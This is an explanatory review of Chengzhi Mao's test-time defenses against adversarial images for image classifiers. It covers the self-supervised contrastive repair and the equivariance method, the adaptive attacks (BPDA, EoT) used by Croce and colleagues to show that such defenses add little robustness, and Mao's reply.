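# Chengzhi Mao's test-time defenses against adversarial images: self-supervision and equivariance

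## Adversarial images and the defenses known by 2021

Chengzhi Mao is an assistant professor of computer science at Rutgers University who received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2023. In papers from 2021 and 2023, he and colleagues at the two universities proposed defenses against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give wrong answers. Both defenses change the image just before the model classifies it and leave the model unchanged. The 2021 method changes the image until a self-supervised loss, a training objective that needs no human labels, is low again. The 2023 method changes it until the model's features (its internal description of the image) are equivariant again, meaning that they shift or rotate with the image. Mao described the general idea in *Reliable Machine Learning via Integrating Context*, a talk from the last year of his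 doctorate. He said that natural images have an intrinsic structure, and that a vision system that uses it can be robust even in the worst case.

### How an attack works

A classifier computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the classification loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise that loss. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a search for the altered image that maximizes the loss while differing from the original image x, whose correct label is y, by less than a budget ε (epsilon). The difference δ between the two images is the adversarial perturbation.

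Most of the results below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories such as cats, trucks and ships. An attack on these images may usually change each pixel value by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget written as 8/255. People rarely notice such a change.

A toy example shows why such small changes can be enough to fool a model. A 32 × 32 color image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image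 that scored 0.5 ("cat") now scores −0.46 ("dog"). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.017.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial images exist because networks behave largely linearly, even though real networks are not weighted sums. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recount this argument in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

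In a real network the attacker cannot read off a fixed weight for each pixel and has to compute a gradient instead, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The direction changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss; the descent is on its negative.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step as

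δ ← project( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ) )

The attack begins with a random perturbation inside the budget. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The "project" step then returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, a pixel with brightness 100 may be allowed to end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step size is 2, and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, 107, and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten such steps to attack images during training and forty to test a model.

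### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require finding the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. Nobody can search the whole space, so testers run a particular attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. That attack may miss harmful perturbations. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) stress in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, the measured value is therefore only an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

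The error can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method reached 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a fifty-step PGD attack, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and needs no tuning by the tester. The gap varies, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. For the models of Bartoldson and colleagues, forty-step PGD with a different loss gives an accuracy only about one point above AutoAttack's. Despite better tools, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests were unreliable, because testers compared mismatched models, ran unverified attack code or gave different attacks uneven amounts of computation.

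The main defense by 2021 was adversarial training. At each training step the developer attacks the current batch of images, usually with PGD, and then updates the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. In effect the developer minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

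But adversarial training does work, up to a point. The version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). By 2021 the best models had reached about 66%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists two of them, at 65.87% and 66.10%, from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with larger models and far more training data, including 300 million synthetic images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%. It took an adversarially trained model and replaced feature values close to their average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

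Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found the 75.28% model still on top and no entry newer than 2024. The model classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, against 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training, so its robustness comes with a loss of about six points of ordinary accuracy.

These figures should be measured against about 90% rather than 100%. In a small study with human subjects, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify only about 90% of such attacked images correctly, because the perturbation has changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fits. They also extrapolated from their training runs and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best model.

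### The case for acting at prediction time

Adversarial training requires the developer to choose the attacks in advance. Mao and colleagues made this their main criticism, arguing that the training must find a single representation that works for every possible attack and that the finished model cannot adapt to the particular attack it faces. For example, Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on perturbations that limit the change to each pixel gives limited protection when the attacker measures the size of the change in another way. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the field as a cycle in which researchers build defenses against specific attacks and others then find an attack that the defense does not cover.

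A test-time defense runs an optimization on each input at prediction time. Croce and colleagues divide such defenses into those that clean the input and those that adjust the model; Mao's clean the input. Because the computation can differ from image to image, the defender can in principle counter an attack that nobody foresaw. A defense that changes only the image also works with a model that someone else has trained, including an adversarially trained one. Adapting at test time had already helped models cope with natural image corruptions such as noise.

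Unlike natural damage, an attacker can adapt to the defense. The defender acts last, but an attacker who has a copy of the defense can run it beforehand and look for a perturbation that survives the repair. Whether test-time defenses work as claimed depends on how well they withstand this attacker.

### Why test-time defenses are hard to test

Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the parameters of the classifier and of any helper network, as well as the repair procedure, but not the outcome of the procedure's random draws. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to design a good one against a test-time defense.

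PGD uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to the input affects the final loss after the defense has repaired the image. If the repair is itself a loop of, say, forty optimization steps, the attacker has to compute the gradient through all forty. Some operations in the loop may have no usable derivative, and over so many steps the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. PGD then fails because it has no useful gradient to follow, even though there may be as many harmful perturbations as before.

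Their method for handling missing or wrong gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense normally to get the repaired image, but replaces the problematic step with a simple approximation when computing gradients. Since a repaired image looks much like the input, the simplest approximation is to assume that the repair changed nothing. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the repaired image and applies it to the unrepaired one. The direction is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is often good enough for the attack to work. Croce and colleagues caution that this approximation can be weaker when the repair takes many iterations.

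Many defenses add noise or draw random samples, so the same image can give different answers on different runs, and the gradient from a single run may be unreliable. An attacker can run the defense several times on the same image and average the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Running time is another problem, because some test-time defenses take hundreds of times as long as the static model, the underlying classifier run in the ordinary way. The attacker has to run the defense at every step, and again for every run that EoT averages. If the defense is 100 times slower and the attacker averages ten runs, the attack takes about a thousand times as much computation as the same attack on the static model. This makes it tempting to use fewer steps or fewer images, but fewer steps weaken the attack and make the defense look more robust.

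A transfer attack is easier to run because it needs no gradient through the repair. The attacker computes the perturbation on one model, here the static one, and then tries it on the defended version. But the perturbation doesn't account for the repair, so a defense that survives has passed only an easy test. AutoAttack is a poor source of such perturbations because it returns the original image whenever it fails to find a successful one. If the static model is fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. Its designers also built AutoAttack for static models, and test-time optimization can stop it from working properly even when the tester runs it directly on the defense.

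### Defenses that failed before 2021

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their defenses held up against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The three researchers used BPDA, EoT and related techniques to break six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially.

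Two of the seven are closely related to Mao's later work because they used a generative model to clean the input before classification. One, by Song and colleagues, fell to 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack only partly succeeded against the other, by Samangouei and colleagues, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits. Imperfections in how that defense worked in practice hindered the attack, but the idea itself offered no protection in theory. The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

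Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for testers. An attack with full access to the model should beat one without it, and an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should succeed every time, since it could replace the image altogether. If the results against a defense violate one of these expectations, the attack has probably stalled.

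Adaptive attacks became the standard way to test new defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defenses from major conferences and broke all of them. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but the paper's attacks were fitted more closely to each defense. Even with a standard procedure, a designer has to show that no attack works, while a single working attack is enough to refute the defense. The designer may also be less motivated to find that attack.

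The maintainers of RobustBench dealt with the problem by excluding randomized models, models whose gradients are zero, and models that optimize during inference from the leaderboard, as Croce and colleagues explain. The 75.28% record therefore applies only to static models, and anyone who proposes a test-time defense also has to supply the adaptive attack.

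## 2021: repairing attacked images with a self-supervised loss

An attacker raises the classification loss, so a defender would like to lower it again. But computing that loss requires the correct label, which the defender does not have. Mao and colleagues proposed lowering a contrastive loss instead, which needs no label. This can only help if attacks raise the contrastive loss too. They found that it was clearly higher for attacked images than for clean ones, even though the attacker had targeted only the classifier.

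A likely reason is that both losses depend on the same internal features. An attack that pushes a cat image's features toward "dog" will probably disturb anything else the network computes from them.

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) had already repaired attacked images at inference time in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, a close predecessor of Mao's method. They did so by lowering a self-supervised loss, such as the error in predicting how far an image has been rotated. Mao and colleagues overlooked this paper when they wrote that no existing work had improved robustness at inference time. Shi, Holtz and Mishne had to train the classifier jointly on the self-supervised task, whereas Mao's method works with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

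### The contrastive loss

The defender makes four altered copies, or views, of the incoming image by cropping it at random, scaling the crop back to full size, distorting the colors and sometimes removing them. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. A view of this image and a view of some other image form a negative pair. A small network turns each view into a list of numbers z, and the loss is

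L_s(x) = − average over pairs (i, j) of y_ij · log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

The pair label y_ij is 1 if both views come from x and 0 otherwise, so negative pairs affect the loss only through the sum in the denominator. The cosine similarity cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The constant τ, set to 0.2, makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity.

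For example, suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its positive partner and 0.1 with each of 100 negatives. The fraction is then about 0.35 and the loss about 1.0. If an attack lowers the positive pair's similarity to 0.5, the fraction drops to 0.07 and the loss rises to about 2.7.

The small network has two fully connected layers and takes features from the classifier's second-to-last layer as input. Features from earlier layers gave smaller gains in robustness. Mao and colleagues trained the network on clean images, with 200 passes through the data for CIFAR-10, and left the classifier unchanged. The defender therefore needs access to the classifier's internal features and a large set of clean images. Mao and colleagues left out blurring, a common alteration in contrastive learning, because it made the repairs too smooth.

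### The repair

Mao and colleagues call their repair a reverse attack. It is essentially PGD with a different loss and the opposite direction. The defender adds a little random noise to the received image x to get a starting point x′, and then repeats one step 40 times:

x′ ← project( x′ − η · gradient of L_s at x′ )

Here η is the step size. The projection keeps every pixel within twice the attacker's budget of its value in the received image, a limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. After the last step, the classifier labels x′ as usual. A defender with limited time can stop after a few steps and still get a good part of the gain.

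Nothing in this procedure forces the image back to the original. The attack may move a pixel by 8/255 and the repair may move it another 16/255 in the same direction, leaving it 24/255 from its clean value. Mao and colleagues also found that, even when the repair restored the correct class, the repaired image's features were on average only about 10% closer to the clean image's features than the attacked image's had been. The repair often seems to move an image back across the boundary between two classes without recovering much of what the attack changed, so the word "reversible" in the paper's title is generous.

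### Reported results

Mao and colleagues added the repair to six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The best result under AutoAttack came from Semi-SL, which was trained with extra unlabeled images. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is an iterative attack that lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Attack on Semi-SL (budget 8/255) | Without repair | With repair | Gain in points |
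|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 62.30% | 64.64% | 2.34 |
| C&W, 200 steps | 60.90% | 63.83% | 2.93 |
| AutoAttack | 60.22% | 67.79% | 7.57 |

The last row is odd because AutoAttack is the weakest of the three attacks when the repair is used. Without the repair it is the strongest, as expected. The defended model scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD for all six classifiers. Croce and colleagues found the reason in 2022.

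The oddity matters because the largest claimed gains depend on it. Mao and colleagues reported gains of over 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and 11.8 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All three figures come from tests against AutoAttack. Under fifty-step PGD, the gains on CIFAR-10 range from 0.5 to 2.3 points.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and larger photographs, they tested one adversarially trained model with an attack budget of 4/255 and did not use AutoAttack. The repair raised its accuracy by about 3 points, for example from 27.81% to 30.88% under C&W. They also tried attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Semi-SL gained 2 to 3 points against these, which gives some support to the claim that the repair carries over to other kinds of attack.

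A classifier without any adversarial training got 0% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right on its own and 34.4% with the repair. This was an easy test, though, because it used a transfer attack.

### The cost on clean images

The defender cannot tell which images an attacker has altered and has to repair all of them, including the clean ones. In *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) reported that on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the 2021 repair raised accuracy under PGD from 63.9% to 65.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 86.6%. They attributed the drop to the repair over-fitting the image to a single self-supervised task. When they added two more tasks, predicting rotation and filling in a missing center, accuracy rose to 65.6% under PGD and 87.7% on clean images.

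The 2021 repair gains 1.4 points on attacked images and loses 3.1 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about two thirds of incoming images are adversarial, which is true for few systems. The tradeoff is better on ImageNet, where Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, measured a drop from 51.5% to 49.2% on clean images and a rise from 26.5% to 29.3% under PGD. Even there, about 45% of images must be adversarial for the repair to break even. A defender may, however, care more about errors that an attacker chooses than about ordinary ones.

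Part of the benefit may have little to do with self-supervision, because any further change to the image may spoil a carefully fitted perturbation. In the same ImageNet test, random changes to the image produced more than half of the total gain, raising accuracy under PGD to 28.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly the same amount as the repair. In 2021 Mao and colleagues had compared their repair with random noise on three smaller datasets and found that the repair gave the better trade-off. The contrastive loss does seem to help, but less than a comparison with no defense suggests.

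### The authors' adaptive attack

Mao and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the defense. Such an attacker could alternate between running the repair and adjusting the perturbation to raise the classification loss of the repaired image. They set this attack aside because its gradients tend to be unstable, which weakens it.

Instead they asked what would make the repair useless. The repair lowers the self-supervised loss, so if an attacked image already has a loss as low as a clean one, there is little left to lower. The attacker should therefore raise the classification loss L_c while keeping the self-supervised loss L_s down, which in practice means maximizing

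L_c(x_a, y) − λ · L_s(x_a)

where x_a is the attacked image, y its correct label, and λ (lambda) the weight on evading the repair. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack on the classifier. The next table has the results for RO, a smaller adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, under attacks of 50 steps.

| λ | RO without repair | RO with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40% | 54.59% |
| 1 | 55.41% | 56.75% |
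| 2 | 57.81% | 58.67% |
| 4 | 60.80% | 60.81% |
| 6 | 62.62% | 62.07% |
| 10 | 64.58% | 63.68% |

At λ = 4 the attacker has neutralized the repair, and beyond that the repair does harm. But the perturbation has to serve two goals within one budget, which makes it worse at fooling the classifier, so accuracy with the repair rises from 54.59% to 60.81%. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" because the attacker must either let the defense work or weaken the attack to counter it. Using 500 steps instead of 50 did not change the pattern. They concluded that the attacker's best choice is λ = 0 and used ordinary attacks on the static model for all their other results.

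This conclusion does not follow. The table compares attacks within one family, and no attack in that family computes gradients through the repair step. Both terms of the formula depend on the attacked image before the repair, so the attacker gets no information about how the repair will change it. The derivation in the paper's appendix begins with both losses evaluated at the repaired image, but it then drops the repair from the classification term and, a few lines later, from the self-supervised term, without justifying either step.

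The reasoning behind the formula is also too strict about what counts as a successful attack. An attacker can succeed by stopping the repair from doing anything, but only needs the repaired image to be misclassified. A perturbation could leave the self-supervised loss high, let the repair run in full, and still produce a wrong answer, yet the λ attack penalizes such perturbations.

An attacker who knows the defense can always ignore it, so if every adaptive attack is weaker than the ordinary one, the tester has probably not found a good adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues make the same point in their recommendations and name this paper as an example.

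There is also direct evidence that a defense can pass this test and have almost no robustness. Shi and colleagues had used the same kind of combined loss against their own defense and found that it didn't help the attacker. They suggested that the added term interferes with the gradient of the classification loss. Croce and colleagues later reduced that defense's robust accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

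A more direct attack, BPDA, was available in 2021. Croce and colleagues later used it with EoT on Mao's defense and measured an accuracy of 58.4%.

### The theoretical argument

Mao and colleagues also gave a proof that restoring natural structure helps. Let Y be the class of the image, X_a the attacked image and S the correct self-supervised label. For the contrastive loss, S is the set of pair labels y_ij.

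By Lemma 1, the static model under attack in effect predicts Y from X_a and a wrong value of S, while the defended model predicts Y from X_a and the correct value. Mao and his coauthors argue that because a network is deterministic, the attacked image already determines the static model's self-supervised prediction, so also conditioning on that prediction changes nothing. For the defended model, they treat the repair as a search for the most probable image given both X_a and the correct S. The equivalence is approximate because an exact prediction would average over all possible repaired images. They use only the most probable one, since sampling many would take a lot of computation.

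Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about accuracy by way of mutual information. The mutual information I(Y; X_a) measures how much knowing the attacked image reduces uncertainty about the class. The conditional version, I(Y; S | X_a), measures how much S reduces the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. The theorem assumes that this second quantity is greater than zero. It then follows that the image and S together contain more information about the class than the image alone:

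I(Y; X_a, S) = I(Y; X_a) + I(Y; S | X_a) > I(Y; X_a)

The link to accuracy is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If H(Y | X_a) is the uncertainty about the class given the image, n the number of classes, and e the error rate of any predictor that uses the image, then

H(Y | X_a) ≤ H(e) + e · log(n − 1)

where H(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. As long as the predictor does better than chance, the right-hand side grows with e, so a given amount of remaining uncertainty forces a minimum error rate. For example, with ten equally common classes and one bit of remaining uncertainty, no predictor can be right more than about 86.5% of the time. If S removes 0.2 bits, the ceiling rises to about 89.8%. The theorem states that the repair raises the upper bound on accuracy in this way and does not lower the lower bound.

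A higher upper bound does not imply higher accuracy. A model that gets 60% right is far below both upper bounds in the example and could still drop to 55% after the repair. The claim about the lower bound assumes that extra information cannot hurt. This is true of an ideal predictor, which can ignore unhelpful information, but the classifier here is a fixed network that has to label whatever image the repair produces. It can do worse, and does on clean images and in the last two rows of the table for RO.

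The assumption that S carries information about the class is a bigger problem. The defender labels a pair 1 if both views come from the incoming image and 0 if one comes from another image. These labels are the same whether the incoming image shows a cat or a truck. Since S never varies, it cannot reduce uncertainty about the class, so I(Y; S | X_a) is zero and the theorem does not apply. The proof of Lemma 1 leads to the same conclusion, because if the attacked image determines the self-supervised label with certainty, the label adds no information about the class once the image is known.

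Other self-supervised labels can satisfy the assumption. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) analyzes training in which the label is a transformation, such as a rotation by an angle that varies from image to image. Given the rotated image, the angle and the class almost always share information. For example, a handwritten digit that looks like a 6 may be an upright 6 or an upside-down 9, and the angle determines which it is. Pair labels do not vary from image to image in this way.

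One could read S more generously as the image's natural structure before the attack, which is closer to the intuition Mao and colleagues give. That structure varies between images and may well reveal the class, but the defender has no access to it. The repair starts from the attacked image and uses fixed networks, random noise and unrelated images, none of which add information about this image's class. The repaired image therefore cannot contain more information about the class than the attacked image. Mao and colleagues extended the theorem to many constraints in 2023 and kept the assumption that each self-supervised label adds information.

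The repair may still help by putting the information that survives in the attacked image into a form the classifier handles better. That would explain the gains against ordinary attacks, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who plans for the repair.

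## 2022: independent attacks on the 2021 defense, and the authors' reply

In 2022 Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defenses and measured a lower robust accuracy for each than its designers had reported. Mao's 2021 defense, one of the nine, kept 58.4% accuracy under their best attack, while the same classifier without the defense kept 59.4%.

### Why AutoAttack looked weak

Croce and colleagues traced the oddly high AutoAttack scores of 2021 to the software's default output. AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the model already misclassified that image. This doesn't matter when scoring only the model under attack, but Mao and his coauthors had computed their attacks on the static model and then passed the returned images, including the unaltered originals, to the repaired one.

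For example, a static model might classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack and 600 under AutoAttack. The attack changes the 300 images on which it succeeds and returns the other 700 unchanged, because it failed on 600 and the model already got 100 wrong. The repair is therefore tested mostly on clean images. If it causes errors on 20 of the 600 and corrects 90 of the 300, the repaired model scores 67%.

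In a proper transfer test, the 600 images would also carry perturbations that raised the loss without changing the answer. Such images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the repair can push some of them across it. If it spoils 50 of them instead of 20, the score drops to 64%. The numbers of spoiled and rescued images are invented, but the two totals are close to the measured ones below. AutoAttack also stops strengthening a perturbation once the answer is wrong, so many of the 300 may be only just misclassified and easy to rescue.

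A test of another defense, proposed by Wu and colleagues, isolates the effect. That defense scored 69.2% when the attack software returned only its successes and 65.9% when it returned the highest-loss version of every image. Mao and colleagues had announced that their 67.79% took first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10, but that ranking depended on the same flaw.

### The attack on the repair

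Croce and colleagues used the released code with Semi-SL, the classifier behind the best 2021 results, and kept the original four views and 40 repair steps. They changed only the batch size, from 512 images to 50, so that the test would run on a single graphics processor. Their main attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Model and attack (budget 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
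|---|---|
| With repair, AutoAttack computed on the static model | 67.0% |
| With repair, APGD computed on the static model | 63.9% |
| Static model, APGD | 59.4% |
| With repair, APGD with BPDA and EoT | 58.4% |
| With repair and a fixed random seed, APGD with BPDA | 56.4% |

The first two rows are checks of the setup. They agree well with the results Mao and his coauthors reported, which were 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under C&W, the strongest attack they tried. The repair therefore improves accuracy by 4.5 points against an attacker who ignores it.

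The fourth row is the adaptive attack, which averages the gradients from 16 runs of the repair at each step. This removes the whole gain and leaves the model one point below the static model. That gap is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 1.6 points if they used 1,000 test images, as they did for most of the other defenses. The test is therefore better evidence that the repair adds nothing than that it does harm.

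For the last row they fixed the random seed, so the repair made the same random choices on every run and the attacker had no randomness to average over. Accuracy fell by another two points. Part of any protection the repair offers therefore comes from its randomness, and with the optimization alone the model is three points less accurate than with no repair.

Even these figures are upper bounds, since a better approximation than BPDA's might find more harmful perturbations.

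The repair also made classification 407 times slower. A system that labels 1,000 images a second without it would manage two or three.

### Negative examples from the attacked batch

The repair needs other images to form the negative pairs of the contrastive loss. According to the 2021 paper, these are selected at random. In the released code, they are the other images in the same batch. The tester attacks the entire batch, so all the negatives are attacked images too.

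This would be awkward in practice because an image's label would depend on which others arrived with it, and a system that received a single image would have no negatives. It also complicates the test, because attacked negatives can weaken the defense as well as the attack.

Croce and colleagues followed the code and let the attacker alter every image in the batch. To check whether this was unfair to the defense, they also wrote a version that took its negatives from a separate set of images hidden from the attacker. This version did no better than the static model, even against transferred APGD, so the 4.5-point gain disappeared even without an adaptive attack.

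They did not explain why. The gain may depend on every image in the batch being attacked, which would rarely happen in real traffic. The result deserves less weight than the main test because it comes from their own reimplementation, and they describe it in two sentences of an appendix without giving a figure.

### The other eight defenses

The table lists all nine defenses by the first author's surname. The static column gives the same classifier's accuracy without the test-time step.

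| Defense | What it does at prediction time | Reported | Measured | Static | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | passes features through a layer designed to damp disturbances | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen (budget 2/255) | corrects the features at each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu | changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
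| Alfarra | changes the image to raise confidence in the model's first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi | lowers a self-supervised loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | moves the image toward what a second network rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang | does the same for a classifier that is already trained | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | lowers a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
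| Yoon | removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the static models (those of Kang, Wu, Alfarra, Hwang and Mao) were already robust. Adding the defense made none of them more robust and made four slightly or clearly less robust. The other four defenses raised accuracy, but from a very low base, and even Yoon's 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

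The defense by Shi and colleagues is the most similar to Mao's. Croce and colleagues tested the version that changes the image until two altered copies get similar predictions. This version repeats a five-step repair with eleven different limits on the size of the change and keeps the result with the lowest loss. The reported accuracy of 51.02% came from a single-step attack computed on the static model. This attack often did more damage than the multi-step PGD attack, which is a known sign of a flawed test.

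To break this defense, they refined BPDA by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images, instead of using only the gradient at the final repaired image. This pushes the whole path of the repair toward a wrong answer. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 3.7%. They report results for Mao's defense only under BPDA with EoT, so it is unclear how much further the refined version would have lowered its accuracy from 58.4%.

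The scores of 3.7% and 58.4% do not show that Mao's repair is better than Shi's, because Shi's classifier had no robustness of its own, while Mao's kept 59.4% without the repair. A fairer comparison is with the 34.4% that Mao's 2021 repair reached on a classifier without adversarial training. That figure came from a transfer attack, and given Shi's result, there is little reason to expect much of it to remain under an adaptive attack.

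Hwang and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack much like Mao's from 2021. It combined the classification loss with the output of their second network, and they found it no stronger than an ordinary attack. BPDA then lowered their defense's accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% under a transfer attack. For all three defenses whose designers had relied on a combined loss to test them (Shi's, Hwang's and Mao's), an attack that ran the repair at every step was much more effective.

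Alfarra's defense makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, which almost never changes the prediction. The high confidence flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on gradients or scores fail, which explains the large reported gain. The gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, which reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defense.

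### Recommendations for testers

Because different attacks worked best against different defenses, Croce and colleagues could not offer one standard test. They recommend starting with transfer attacks that keep the highest-loss perturbation for every image, even if it failed to fool the static model. Testers should then try attacks that use only the model's outputs, and strong gradient attacks on the complete defense. If gradients are unusable, testers should try several approximations for BPDA, and if the defense is random, they should use EoT or fix the seed. Croce and colleagues also ask designers to weigh any gain against the extra computation.

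They wrote that their results "do not challenge the whole idea" of test-time defenses, and that such defenses could still bring large gains. For example, they suggested that extra computation by the defender might force the attacker to do even more. The failure of nine defenses does not rule this out, but none of the nine achieved it.

### The reply in the 2023 paper

Mao and colleagues replied in a footnote to their 2023 paper on equivariance. They argued that a batch size of 50 weakens the contrastive defense because the loss has fewer negatives to compare. They ran BPDA against the defense on ImageNet with what they called the original batch size of 400, and the defended model kept 28.8% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for the undefended model.

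The objection is reasonable in principle, and Croce and colleagues had acknowledged that the smaller batch might hurt the defense. But their transfer attacks at batch size 50 gave nearly the same accuracies as the 2021 paper had reported. If the smaller batch had seriously weakened the repair, those accuracies should have been lower. A large batch might still matter against adaptive attacks alone, though nobody has given a reason why it would.

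The figure of 400 is also puzzling. The 2021 paper lists batch sizes of 1,024 for its small CIFAR-10 model, 512 for larger ones such as Semi-SL, and 87 for ImageNet. Mao and colleagues had reported a gain of about three points against ordinary attacks with the batch of 87, which is not much larger than 50.

The new result does not overturn the old one, because the test used a different dataset, a different classifier and a budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255. It also covered only 2% of ImageNet, or about 1,000 images if the sample came from the usual 50,000 test images. The gain of 2.3 points would then amount to about 23 images. Random noise alone scored 28.0% under the same attack, which leaves 0.8 points, or about eight images, for the contrastive loss.

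The attack also appears to have been weaker than the one from 2022. Mao and colleagues describe BPDA without averaging over random draws, although the contrastive repair picks its crops and color changes at random. In another of their tests, an adversarially trained model labeled every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. With the contrastive repair, the model scored 28.5 under BPDA and 28.1 under ordinary PGD, so the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one.

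BPDA was much more effective on models without adversarial training, where it removed most of the contrastive repair's apparent protection by taking the repair into account. On PASCAL VOC, the repaired model's mIoU fell from 18.7 under PGD to 5.5 under BPDA, below the undefended model's 6.5. On MS-COCO, it fell from 14.8 to 2.4, compared with 2.6 without a defense. These tasks do not suit the method because, as Mao and colleagues point out, contrastive learning works best when an image shows one main object.

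The footnote does not mention the version with hidden negatives. This omission is the larger gap in the reply, because the repair failed against an ordinary transfer attack in that version.

### Later tests

Two later papers are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, including Mao, 2023) compares a new defense with a contrastive repair. The tests used an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and attacks computed on the classifier alone, without taking the repair into account. Under PGD at 8/255, the repair made almost no difference to accuracy (20.33% with it, 20.38% without). It raised accuracy from 16.08% to 18.84% under AutoAttack, and from 40.82% to 43.37% under a C&W attack that limits the overall size of the perturbation. So the contrastive repair does not reliably help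 even against attacks that ignore it.

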